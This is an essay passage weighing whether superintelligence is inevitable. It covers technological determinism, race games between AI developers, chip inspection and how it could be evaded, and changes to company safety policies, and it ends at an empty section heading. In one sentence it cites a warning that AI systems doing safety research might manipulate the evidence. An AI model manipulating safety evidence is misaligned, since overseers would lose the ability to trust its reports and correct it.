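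G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that being natural does not make something good. In the chapter *Naturalistic Ethics*, he discussed the maxim that people should live naturally, and objected that if "natural" means "normal", the excellence of Socrates or Shakespeare was not natural. He also rejected the claim that "good" means "natural", using what philosophers call the open question argument. If the two words meant the same thing, asking whether something natural is good would be as silly as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. The question is not silly, because two people who understand both words can agree that building machines is natural and still disagree about whether it is good.

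Moore concluded that goodness is a simple property that nobody can analyse in non-moral terms, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* explains. Many philosophers think he went too far, because it can be an open question whether two things are the same even when they are. People once wondered whether water was H₂O, for example, and it turned out to be. But this objection does little to support the claim that natural things are good, because chemists had to show that water is H₂O, and nobody has shown that being natural is the same as being good.

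### Inquiry as part of a good life

A better argument for leaving the builders alone rests on the explicit moral premise that finding things out and making things are good because human lives go worse without them, not merely because they are natural. Aristotle began his *Metaphysics* by saying that all humans by nature desire to know, and he thought that people live well by using their abilities well. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum includes the use of imagination and thought among the things that a decent society must make possible for everyone. On this view, a government that banned discovery and invention would harm people even if it kept them safe.

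This is a strong objection to banning inquiry in general, but a weaker one to stopping the training of larger models, which would leave nearly all of science unaffected. Some researchers would still lose the work they care about most, and that loss matters. But researchers already accept limits for the sake of other people. Medical researchers, for example, need their subjects' consent, and it would be odd to say that this rule has damaged the researchers' lives.

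The environmental writer Bill McKibben went further in *Enough* (2003), which is mainly about the genetic engineering of children but also covers robotics. He described training for a marathon and finishing it far behind the winners. He argued that if his parents had bought him genes for endurance, he could not have known how much of the achievement was his, and the technology would have taken away what made the running worthwhile. McKibben thought that people could recognise when they had enough power over nature, and stop there. He also thought that humans are unique in being able to refuse what they are able to do. That last claim is no better as a moral argument than Altman's remark about tool-builders, because a trait can be uniquely human and still be bad. The marathon example is more persuasive because it appeals to the value of striving, which McKibben's opponents share.

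People who already have enough find it easier to say "enough." Nearly five million children died before their fifth birthday in 2023, and their parents did not have enough medicine. McKibben could answer that he did not object to treating the sick, including with gene therapy. He objected to redesigning healthy people. That kind of line is harder to draw for AI, because the same model can find a drug for a sick child and take over the chemist's thinking.

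In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "result machine" that would produce in the world any result its user would have produced. He found it disturbing because it would live people's lives for them. An AI system that does research comes close to such a machine. If inquiry is good because of what people do and become when they inquire, a machine that does it for them does not provide that good, however many cures it finds. The cures would still be a separate and excellent reason to build it.

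People may keep striving after machines outdo them, as they have in chess, which has become more popular since a computer beat the world champion in 1997. But people play chess for its own sake, whereas malaria researchers want to get rid of malaria, and it would be wrong to turn down a cure in order to keep looking for one. If machines found the answers first, research would become more like chess. Some researchers would be happy with that, but others would miss doing work that people needed.

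People could still understand what the machines found. A mathematician who works through one of the proofs in OpenAI's 722 manuscripts learns why the theorem is true, and misses only the discovery. Such understanding is a large part of what Aristotle valued, and AI could make it available to many more people. But people would have to be able to follow the results and care enough to try. The New Atlantis points out that curiosity is a human characteristic, which our mechanical successors may not share. A system can produce proofs without wanting to know anything. If it also chose the questions and reached answers that no person could follow, nobody would gain the understanding that Aristotle valued.

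## Whether technologies arrive inevitably

Many people believe that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it, a view scholars call technological determinism. If they are right, step 4 of the argument, that nobody can halt AI progress, could be true even if people had no special urge to build machines.

People who call a technology inevitable may mean that it will come at some time (eventual inevitability), by a given date (dated inevitability) or in a given form (specific inevitability). In 1870, for example, someone could have predicted that people would one day talk over wires, that they would do so by 1880, or that they would use a device like the one Alexander Graham Bell patented in 1876. The first prediction could have come true even if the second failed, and both could have come true with a different device.

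A permanent halt is impossible if superintelligence is eventually inevitable. Pausing or slowing its development is impossible only if it will arrive by a date that no policy can change, and steering it is impossible only if nobody can change the form it takes.

### Inventions made more than once

Lawyers for Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost the same telephone on the same day, 14 February 1876, and accounts still differ on who was first. Such coincidences are the main evidence for determinism. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any one inventor.

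The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem. Knowledge is hard to take back, but governments and companies influence how many investigators work on a problem when they decide each year what work to fund.

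The evidence that individual inventors are replaceable is good. In *Convergence*, a chapter of *What Technology Wants*, Kelly (2010) cites a 1974 survey of 1,718 American academic scientists. Of these, 46 per cent believed that someone had beaten them to a result once or twice, and another 16 per cent believed it had happened more often. He also cites a study of patent disputes between near-simultaneous inventors, which found that in 70 per cent of cases both sides could prove they had a working model within a year of each other. The patent figure exaggerates how close inventors usually are, because people who invent the same thing twenty years apart rarely end up in such a dispute. Still, a single scientist who refuses to work on AI will probably not delay it much.

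But coincidences are also what chance would produce. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price, in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), imagined a thousand blindfolded men reaching at random for a thousand apples. If each apple attracts μ hands on average, the chance that exactly k hands reach it is approximately

P(k) = μᵏ e^(−μ) / k!

If 1,000 men each reach at random for one of 1,000 apples (μ = 1), two men reach for the same apple in about 184 cases and three men in about 61. These figures are close to Merton's counts of 179 discoveries made by two people and 51 made by three. The psychologist Dean Simonton later found a similar pattern in 1,546 cases, and Kelly takes it as a sign that inventors are almost interchangeable. But the same formula implies that nobody touches about 368 of the apples, so the pattern could equally be a sign that people miss a large share of what they could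 find at any given time. If the men kept reaching at random, less than 1 per cent of the apples would remain untouched after five rounds. The model therefore supports the claim that a discovery will eventually be made much better than the claim that it will be made at a particular time, and only for as long as people keep reaching.

Lists of simultaneous inventions like Ogburn and Thomas's also leave out technologies that nobody built. The researcher Katja Grace has collected examples of valuable technologies that people chose not to pursue. The inventors on the lists were also less independent than they seem. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading the same book on population by Thomas Malthus. Their case suggests that Victorian scientists would have found the theory without Darwin, but not that a society with other interests would have found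 it at the same time.

Kelly does not believe that the specific form of a technology is inevitable. At least 23 people made incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison, with different filaments, wires and bases, and Kelly concludes that the electric bulb was inevitable but that no particular bulb was. The difference can be important. During the Second World War, six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States separately worked out the formula for a nuclear chain reaction. Four treated it as theory, while two used it in their experiments, and one of those two built a bomb.

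### Societies that never met

In *Progression of the Inevitable*, Kelly admits that convincing proof of inevitability would require rerunning history to see whether the same inventions appeared. The closest thing to a second run is a society that developed on its own. In *The future of AI is already written*, an essay published by their company Mechanize, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) point out that the Aztecs had been cut off from Europe for more than 10,000 years when Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519. Yet both the Aztecs and the Spanish had irrigated fields, street grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies. The essay concludes that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

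Even if isolated societies show that some technologies are bound to come, these can come thousands of years apart. People in Mesopotamia were writing more than two thousand years before anyone in Mesoamerica, and nobody in the Americas was smelting iron when Cortés landed. The essay lists the wheel as something that separate civilisations invented, but Mesoamericans put wheels on small clay figures and not on carts, probably because they had no animals to pull carts. The Incas governed some ten million people without a written script, keeping records on knotted cords.

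Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of AI, suspects that people see convergence partly because of how they choose their examples. In *No True Scotland*, he notes that if "civilisation" means a society with monumental buildings, roads and a standing army, it is circular to say that all civilisations developed them. Cahokia, a complex and hierarchical society in North America, had no writing. Much of the evidence has also disappeared, so nobody knows how many unusual technologies left no trace. In the second century, for example, the Kushan people built wooden towers at least 400 feet tall near modern Peshawar, but they burned down completely after repeated lightning strikes.

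Barnett and colleagues compare technology to evolution, which produced camera-like eyes separately in vertebrates and in octopuses and their relatives. The comparison is good, but it supports Kelly's view more than theirs. The nerve fibres in our eyes run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they pass through the retina, while those in an octopus's eye run behind the cells and leave no blind spot.

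### What "eventually" depends on

The economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) defended technological determinism in *Do Machines Make History?*, arguing that technology follows a roughly fixed sequence because each step needs both the knowledge and the industrial skill that earlier steps provide. Hero of Alexandria described a steam-driven toy in the first century, for example, but nobody could build James Watt's engine until workshops could bore an accurate cylinder.

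But Heilbroner thought technology's power varied from age to age. He considered determinism mainly a problem of a period in which markets had freed technical change and institutions for guiding it were still weak. In a later essay, which Maas quotes, he wrote that technical change before capitalism seems "more contingent" because no "economic force field" directed it. On this account, technology looks unstoppable today partly because of how our economies work, which people can change, though not easily.

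The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a broader claim about the whole future, which he called the technological completion conjecture. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), he proposed that if scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture does not specify when, and Bostrom accepted that funding could bring some capabilities sooner and others later. He also noted that the conjecture would be false if research in general continued but people never developed some particular technology. A lasting ban on superintelligence would be such a case, so the conjecture cannot prove that a ban would fail.

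A simple calculation shows how little eventual inevitability says about timing. Suppose that superintelligence has a constant yearly rate of arrival, r. The chance that it has arrived by year T is then

1 − exp(−rT).

If r is 0.2, the median arrival time is 3.5 years, and the chance of arrival within five years is 63 per cent. If a policy halves r to 0.1, the median becomes 6.9 years and the five-year chance falls to 39 per cent. Over fifty years the chance is above 99 per cent in both cases, and in the long run arrival is certain. So someone can believe that superintelligence is inevitable and still consistently work to delay it, because the policy in this example would add more than three years to the median.

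Even the certainty depends on r staying above zero and not dwindling toward it too quickly. Suppose r starts at 0.1 but shrinks by about a tenth every year, perhaps because governments tighten their control of chips and researchers move to other fields. The chance that superintelligence *ever* arrives is then only about 63 per cent. In reality, r may well rise instead, with each advance making the next more likely. But how r changes depends partly on what people do, and so does whether superintelligence ever arrives.

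### "The future of AI is already written"

Barnett and colleagues make a stronger claim than Heilbroner or Bostrom. They expect humanity to develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order, in roughly the same way" whatever it chooses now. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but not stop it. They therefore deny that society can choose AI that assists workers over AI that replaces them. In their example, a worker with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a factory could make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once.

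The cleaning example explains why companies will want full automation, but laws and customers also influence what companies sell. Autopilots do most of the flying on long journeys, yet regulators have so far required two pilots on large airliners. They may eventually drop this rule, but keeping pilots on board for decades would still have changed the outcome.

The essay argues that countries can restrain a technology more easily when they have a substitute for it. Countries could limit nuclear power because they still had coal and gas. Nothing else does what nuclear weapons do, and several states built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. The authors expect AI to resemble the weapons, since it could raise productivity in almost every kind of work. Their other examples are the printing press, British industrial machinery and encryption software, which all spread despite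 governments' attempts to control them. These attempts all began after somebody had built the technology, so they are better evidence about whether a government can contain an existing technology than about whether people can decide not to build one.

Barnett and colleagues concede that human cloning looks like a counterexample. They answer that cloning would take decades or centuries to give a country any real advantage, and that its absence for one generation is little evidence against their claim. This is reasonable, but it makes the claim hard to test, because they can say that any technology that hasn't appeared may still arrive later.

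They do not treat the date as settled either. Their best evidence that technologies arrive at a set time is that OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, only about two years after enough computing power to train such a model first became available, by their estimate from Nvidia's sales. But the essay also argues that people should bring about full automation sooner, for medical cures and abundance, and it ends by advertising jobs for software engineers who want to "accelerate the inevitable", which would be pointless if nobody could change the date.

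In *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply published on his newsletter, Keller calls himself a technological determinist "compared to most". He accepts, for instance, that whether people grow rice or wheat affects how they organise their societies. But he points out that not all water is in the ocean. Some is in clouds and mountain lakes, and some ice has stayed frozen for more than a million years. The Amish still live without much of modern technology, but they are weaker evidence than the ice because they limit only what they use and do not try to stop their neighbours from inventing things.

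Keller's better argument is that how an inevitable change happens still matters. He thinks the British Empire was bound to lose its colonies, because Britain was too small to run them for ever. But Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while Indian independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. The manner of independence mattered to the families who lost their homes, even if independence was coming anyway. Keller argues that people who speed AI up leave society less time to prepare, and should defend that choice instead of pretending to be "innocent agents of gravity". He does not want America to stop AI on its own, however, and he worries about children who would die because technology came too late.

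In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit disputes the assumption that humanity will always be as badly coordinated as it is now. Kulveit sees a trend towards a civilisation that can act on purpose and choose among possible technologies. The trend is debatable, and it may be too slow to affect AI. But Barnett and colleagues need to show that it will fail, and their examples come from a world with much weaker international institutions or none. *Human agency at stake* accepts that automation is inevitable but denies that this is what limits human agency.

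### The simple recipe

Amodei made a more technical case for inevitability in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable", eight months before he publicly argued for pacing it. His first reason was that the formula for powerful AI is "incredibly simple", so that it almost emerges by itself from the right combination of data and computing power. He thought its creation "was probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor", or arguably when people learned to control fire. His second reason was that other companies and authoritarian countries would continue building it if some developers stopped.

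The recipe is simple enough that many different people could discover it, which is a reason to think someone eventually would, but its simplicity is little help in predicting when. People had controlled fire for hundreds of thousands of years before engineers at Bell Labs built the first transistor in 1947. Amodei needs his second reason, competition, to get from "probably inevitable" to "cannot be slowed".

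Scarce ingredients can also delay a technology whose recipe is simple. Amodei's plan for what he called a "slight moderation" relied on the scarcity of chips. Democratic countries would deny chips and chip-making equipment to autocracies, and use the resulting lead to build AI more carefully. He expected this to work for a few years at most, because the autocracies would eventually make their own chips. Even a few years would be a substantial delay to a technology that he thought might be only one or two years away.

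Allan Dafoe, who at the time directed frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, gave a more careful argument about when technologies arrive in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. Researchers knew the main method for training neural networks long before computing was cheap enough to make it useful. Once computing is cheap, he argued, any doctoral student can experiment, so somebody will probably make the breakthrough soon. Dafoe concluded that a given advance is likely to happen within a limited period.

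Such periods can be very long when few people are looking. People had cloth and fire for thousands of years before the Montgolfier brothers' balloon first carried passengers in 1783. AI now attracts far more money and talent than balloons ever did, so Dafoe's argument is much stronger for AI. But the price of computing has fallen because companies spent heavily on better chips, and it would fall more slowly if they spent less.

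### Bicycles, tomatoes and the word "AI"

In a 1984 paper, the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker challenged the idea that a design wins because it is the best. They founded an approach called the social construction of technology. Their main example was the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s, which athletic young men loved because it was fast and daring, while many women and older men thought it was dangerous. The two groups disagreed about what a bicycle was for, so engineers had no single problem for which one design could be the best solution.

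The air-filled tyre first appeared as a way to reduce vibration, and racing cyclists, who did not mind vibration, laughed at it. When riders with the new tyres began winning races, the racers came to see them as a way to go faster. The low "safety" bicycle, with a chain and two wheels of similar size, became standard in the 1890s. This history is strong evidence against specific inevitability but weaker evidence against eventual inevitability, since it is hard to believe that industrial societies would never have adopted some kind of bicycle. The modern bicycle still looks much like the safety bicycle, which suggests that physics and the human leg limited the choice of design.

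The political theorist Langdon Winner criticised both determinists and constructivists. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), he took seriously the feeling that technology is out of control, but traced it to people who start changes and then fail to notice or direct the consequences. He later complained that constructivists study the groups that shaped an invention and overlook people who never had a say. His example was the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s. It suited large farms, and the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Nobody had plotted against the small growers, but the university could have spent its money on machines for them instead.

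The linguist Emily Bender doubts that AI is a single thing whose arrival anyone could predict. In *The AI Con* (2025), she and the sociologist Alex Hanna call "AI" a marketing term that does not refer to a coherent set of technologies. A program that transcribes speech and one that scores loan applications may have little in common apart from the label. If so, saying "AI is inevitable" is like saying "transport is inevitable", which is no reason to accept a particular motorway. This objection is strong against people who infer from one product's success that all the others are inevitable. It is weaker against claims about superintelligence, which is defined by what a system can do, whatever its design.

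### When competition takes the choice away

Constructivists usually study particular decisions in detail, whereas determinists tend to look at change over centuries. Dafoe argued in 2015 that both can be right at their own scale. He compares determinists to someone who notices that the sea rises and falls with the Moon's position. Scientists who study how wind and stones make waves might wrongly dismiss this pattern because they see nothing pulling the water.

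Dafoe proposes that military and economic competition pulls societies toward new technologies. He is answering an old objection to determinism, that technology merely opens a door and forces nobody to go through it: "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Any one group can reject a new technology, but if another group adopts it and becomes richer or stronger, the first may eventually have to adopt it too or lose its land, trade or independence. This can happen even if everybody preferred the old way of life. People have much more freedom to choose when competition is weak or the technology gives little advantage.

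Dafoe's main case is Japan, whose rulers restricted firearms and most foreign contact for over two centuries. Historians dispute his claim that the Japanese lost the technology altogether, but Japan certainly fell behind Western armies. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steam-powered warships to demand that Japan open itself to trade, and promised to come back with more. Within about fifteen years the old government had fallen, and the new one set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Japan's restrictions had lasted so long partly because the sea made the country hard to invade.

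On this account, determinism is true under certain conditions, which can change. Dafoe says that military competition has declined greatly in the modern era, though he thinks the fear of falling behind a rival still influences governments. His account also explains how a technology spreads better than it explains why anyone builds it first. Perry could put pressure on Japan because his steamships already existed. Nobody has a superintelligence yet, so companies and governments are trying to build one today mostly because they expect that a rival will.

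## Whether competition makes stopping impossible

Step 3 of the argument, that others will continue if some developers stop, rests on incentives rather than human nature. Even a company whose managers found AI boring would have a reason to build it if they expected to lose customers to a rival.

But step 3 covers only the case in which some developers stop and others do not. Step 4, that nobody can halt AI, also requires that the developers could never all stop together. Whether they could all stop together depends on what each would gain or lose.

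### Two games

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) describes several simple games with made-up payoffs. Two developers each choose to race or hold back. A developer that races loses 1 unit. If only one races and there is no disaster, it takes 10 units from the other. If either races, there is a probability *p* of a disaster in which each loses 10 units. On average, a developer that races alone gets 9 − 20*p*, one that holds back while the other races gets −10, and two racers get −1 − 10*p* each. If both hold back, both get 0.

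If the chance of disaster is 10 per cent, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, 7 |
| **A races** | 7, −10 | −2, −2 |

Racing gets A 7 instead of 0 if B holds back, and −2 instead of −10 if B races. So A should race whatever it expects B to do, and so should B. Both end up with −2, when they could have had 0 by holding back. A promise to hold back would not help, because each would gain by breaking it.

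If the chance of disaster is 50 per cent, the same rules produce a stag hunt, a game named after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **A races** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

A should still race if B races, but it should now hold back if B does. Suppose A thinks that B will hold back with probability *q*. Holding back is then worth −10(1 − *q*) to A, and racing is worth −*q* − 6(1 − *q*). These are equal when *q* is 0.8, so each developer should hold back only if it is more than 80 per cent confident that the other will. Two developers who would both prefer to stop could easily be less confident than that and race anyway.

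### What developers believe about the danger

With Grace's numbers, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma if *p* is below 45 per cent and a stag hunt if it is between 45 and 90 per cent. Within the stag hunt, the confidence they need in each other is 0.9/*p* − 1, which falls from 80 per cent at even odds of disaster to 20 per cent when *p* is 75 per cent. Above 90 per cent, a developer should hold back even if its rival doesn't. Grace compares such cases to eating sand, which almost nobody does, even without a treaty, because people know it would harm them. If AI is that dangerous to whoever builds it, accurate information could largely replace a treaty, though some people might still build it because they are irrational or have unusual values.

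Grace stresses that the numbers are invented, and the results are sensitive to them. If a disaster means a loss of 100 units instead of 10, which seems modest for human extinction, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the chance of disaster is about 8 per cent. She reported in 2022 that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 per cent, which is close to that threshold. She also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If the chance of disaster were 50 per cent with one racer and 95 per cent with two, a developer facing a racer would do slightly better to hold back, even in the original version.

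The developers may also disagree about the danger. Suppose A thinks the chance of disaster is 10 per cent and B thinks it is 60 per cent. A will race regardless. B would hold back if it were at least 50 per cent confident that A would too, but it knows that A will race, so it races as well. Persuading A of the danger would therefore be more useful than persuading B. One optimist can lead a developer who thinks disaster is more likely than not to join the race, which may be why some people who warn about AI also build it.

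That takes evidence, which is often unclear. Anthropic (2026) wrote that because its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but that these tests are not enough to show the risk is high. By the time longer laboratory studies finish, more powerful models are available.

Racing is not always the best response to a rival who is determined to race. In one of Grace's more detailed models, unsafe AI has a 7 per cent chance of destroying the world, and the rival spends nothing on safety. Moving from no safety work to full safety work lowers a developer's chance of finishing first from 50 per cent to zero, but the rival also gets half the benefit of that work. The developer still does best to go as slowly as possible, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than winning. The result would change if the rival ignored the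 safety work or was much more likely to misuse its victory.

### When knowing more makes a race worse

Real developers can also choose how carefully to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for *n* teams. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, so safety slows a team down. The AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

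Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ / (en),

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. More teams and more enmity both lead to less safety. A larger μ leads to more, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

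Armstrong and his colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% |

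It is always safest for teams to know no one's capability, not even their own, because a team that knows it is weak cuts safety to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close does the same to stay ahead. But when enmity and μ are both low, as in the last column, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own, because a leader that knows it is well ahead can be careful without losing its lead.

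The teams in the model cannot make agreements. Under an agreement, each developer would need to know whether its rivals were keeping their word, not how good their models were. An inspector could confirm that nobody was running a forbidden training run without revealing anyone's test scores. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of a company post, describes a different approach, in which OpenAI has decided to publish how its perplexity scores, a measure of how well a model predicts text, change over time so that companies can judge when a model reaches a shared safety threshold. If bitter rivals had not agreed on any threshold, the same figures could make the race more dangerous.

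### Checking on a rival

A developer would find it hard to hide everything it needs to train a frontier model. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies. A government with sales records from these firms and from the companies that design and sell the chips could work out roughly where most of the chips went. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, and satellites can photograph their buildings and cooling equipment.

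Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips should occasionally record a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors could then examine a random sample of chips and compare the records with the developer's own account. If a forbidden run uses a fraction *f* of all chips and inspectors examine *k* of them, their chance of finding at least one chip from the run is

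1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

If a training run used 10,000 chips out of a million, inspectors who examined 300 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one chip used in the run. This assumes that the inspectors know about all the chips and that nobody can fake the records.

Such odds would turn the prisoner's dilemma above into a stag hunt. Suppose inspectors catch 95 per cent of cheats, early enough for the other developer to join the race on equal terms. A cheat then usually gets −2 instead of 7, or about −1.6 on average, so a developer does better to hold back as long as the other does too. Inspection also greatly reduces the harm from misplaced trust, and each developer now needs to be only about 21 per cent confident that the other will hold back. Inspectors could therefore miss a few cheats, provided they caught the rest quickly.

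More efficient algorithms would make training runs harder for inspectors to detect. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. If this continued for four years, a training run that once needed 10,000 chips would need about 156, and inspectors who examined 300 chips would find it less than 5 per cent of the time.

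Inspectors could also miss a developer who started with someone else's model. If a company publishes the numbers that make up a trained model, or a thief copies them, other people can skip the most expensive stage of training and adapt the model with far fewer chips. RAND, a research organisation cited by Anthropic, judged that it is "currently not possible" to provide security that would stop top-priority operations by the most capable cyber powers. However, the risk of theft weakens the case for racing, because a developer that pulls ahead may be doing the work for whoever steals its model.

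Distrust between the United States and China makes all of this harder. The American government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and China has been building up its own chip industry. As more chips come from factories that outsiders cannot monitor, a count based on a few suppliers becomes less reliable. Each government might also suspect that the other wanted inspections to spy. The United States and the Soviet Union had similar suspicions and still agreed to inspect each other's missiles, but missiles are easier to count than training runs.

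Grace draws a more hopeful conclusion from the common American worry that China would press ahead if the United States slowed down. If that worry is all that keeps the United States from slowing down, then China is in an excellent position to end the race by proposing that both slow down. The same would be true with the countries reversed.

### When AI speeds up AI research

A developer that pauses alone normally falls behind by about the length of the pause. Recursive self-improvement could make it fall further behind, because a rival's AI systems would speed up the rival's research during the pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) sets a threshold at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. A rival with such a model would make a year of progress at that pace during a six-month pause. If the rival's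 better models then sped up its research again, the developer would resume work with weaker models and might never catch up.

A short race also makes cheating harder to punish. When rivals in a prisoner's dilemma expect to face each other for years, each may hold back because it fears that if it raced, the other would race from then on. That threat is a weak deterrent if a developer could gain a decisive lead within months.

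Nobody knows how large *m* will become. Experiments need chips and time however clever the researchers are, and discoveries leak. But if *m* becomes large, developers will also have less time to notice mistakes. Anthropic warns that AI systems at this stage might do much of the research behind safety assessments and be very capable of manipulating the evidence. Pausing alone would therefore put a developer at a greater disadvantage at about the time when a joint pause became more valuable.

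### What two companies changed in their rules

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Before doing so, OpenAI would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

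If OpenAI kept to these conditions, the clause could not start a race to the bottom, because OpenAI could lower its safeguards only after a less careful rival had, and not as far. But OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met the conditions. The clause may also not last, since Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the framework.

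In its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It removed that commitment in February 2026. An executive told TIME that it did not make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. In the new policy, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

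The company added that this situation had "not yet arisen". It was acting on a forecast about its rivals, and doing so can help make the forecast true. A competitor that reads the new policy has less reason to expect Anthropic to stop, and in a stag hunt that is a reason to race. Besides competition, Anthropic blamed ambiguous tests and a political climate hostile to regulation for the change.

Anthropic retained some of its promises to delay. It promised to hold back a highly capable model until it could argue strongly that catastrophic risk was contained, if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon build such a model. It also promised to delay if all competitors with such models could show strong protections that it had not yet matched. This is close to how a player in a stag hunt should behave, though a single careless competitor would release Anthropic from these promises.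 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still lists an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

The two rules are good evidence that these companies are unwilling to hold back alone. They are weaker evidence that holding back alone would be wrong, because each company also had a commercial reason to loosen its rules. Both companies said that, under certain conditions, they would stay careful if their rivals did, which counts against the claim that they could never all stop together.

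### "If I don't, someone else will"

An engineer considering a job at one of these companies may use the same reasoning that the companies use about the race. Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, imagined a scientist who considers working on chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover noted that a hired killer or a guard at a gas chamber could say the same. The comparison makes the excuse look bad, but Glover thought it hard to refute for anyone who judges actions by their consequences.

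He did not think it helped to ask "What if everyone did that?" A full description of the scientist's act has to include the fact that someone else would otherwise do the work, and the answer then tends to be the same as before. Leaving out such facts can be disastrous. For example, a country that disarmed without considering how others would react might be destroyed.

Glover looked instead for consequences that the excuse leaves out. A scientist who refuses can look for more useful work, which his replacement might never have chosen to do. Refusing on principle may also influence his colleagues, and Glover wrote that such acts "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". A scientist who takes the job while opposing the research will look like a hypocrite and may get used to deceiving people. Refusals can also encourage further refusals, just as people who abandon a currency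 make others less willing to hold it. Glover called this a spiral.

The excuse also fails when many people each add a little to a harm. Glover imagined 100 armed bandits who each steal a villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week, troubled by conscience, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager can notice what any one bandit takes, but the villagers are just as hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm. If several AI companies each make the race slightly faster, none of them can dismiss its own contribution just because it is small.

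The excuse sometimes succeeds. Glover accepted that the consequences might favour taking the job if the scientist was little known, had a large family to support and had almost no chance of other work. Some people would say he should still refuse, so that the evil does not come through him. Glover took this principle from Alexander Solzhenitsyn and admired people who live by it, but thought it could mean keeping one's own hands clean while other people suffer for it.

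The excuse is much weaker for a leading AI company than for Glover's scientist. There are only a few such companies, and rivals and governments watch what they do. If one stopped, the others could hire its staff and buy its chips, but they would probably need time to replace its work. Even a few months' delay might be valuable.

People inside AI companies usually argue that someone *less responsible* would build it instead. This is a different claim, because it implies that the company's choice matters. To support it, a company would have to show that it is more careful than its likely replacement, and that this care does more good than the harm the company does by competing and making everyone else hurry.

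## Technologies that were held back, and for how long

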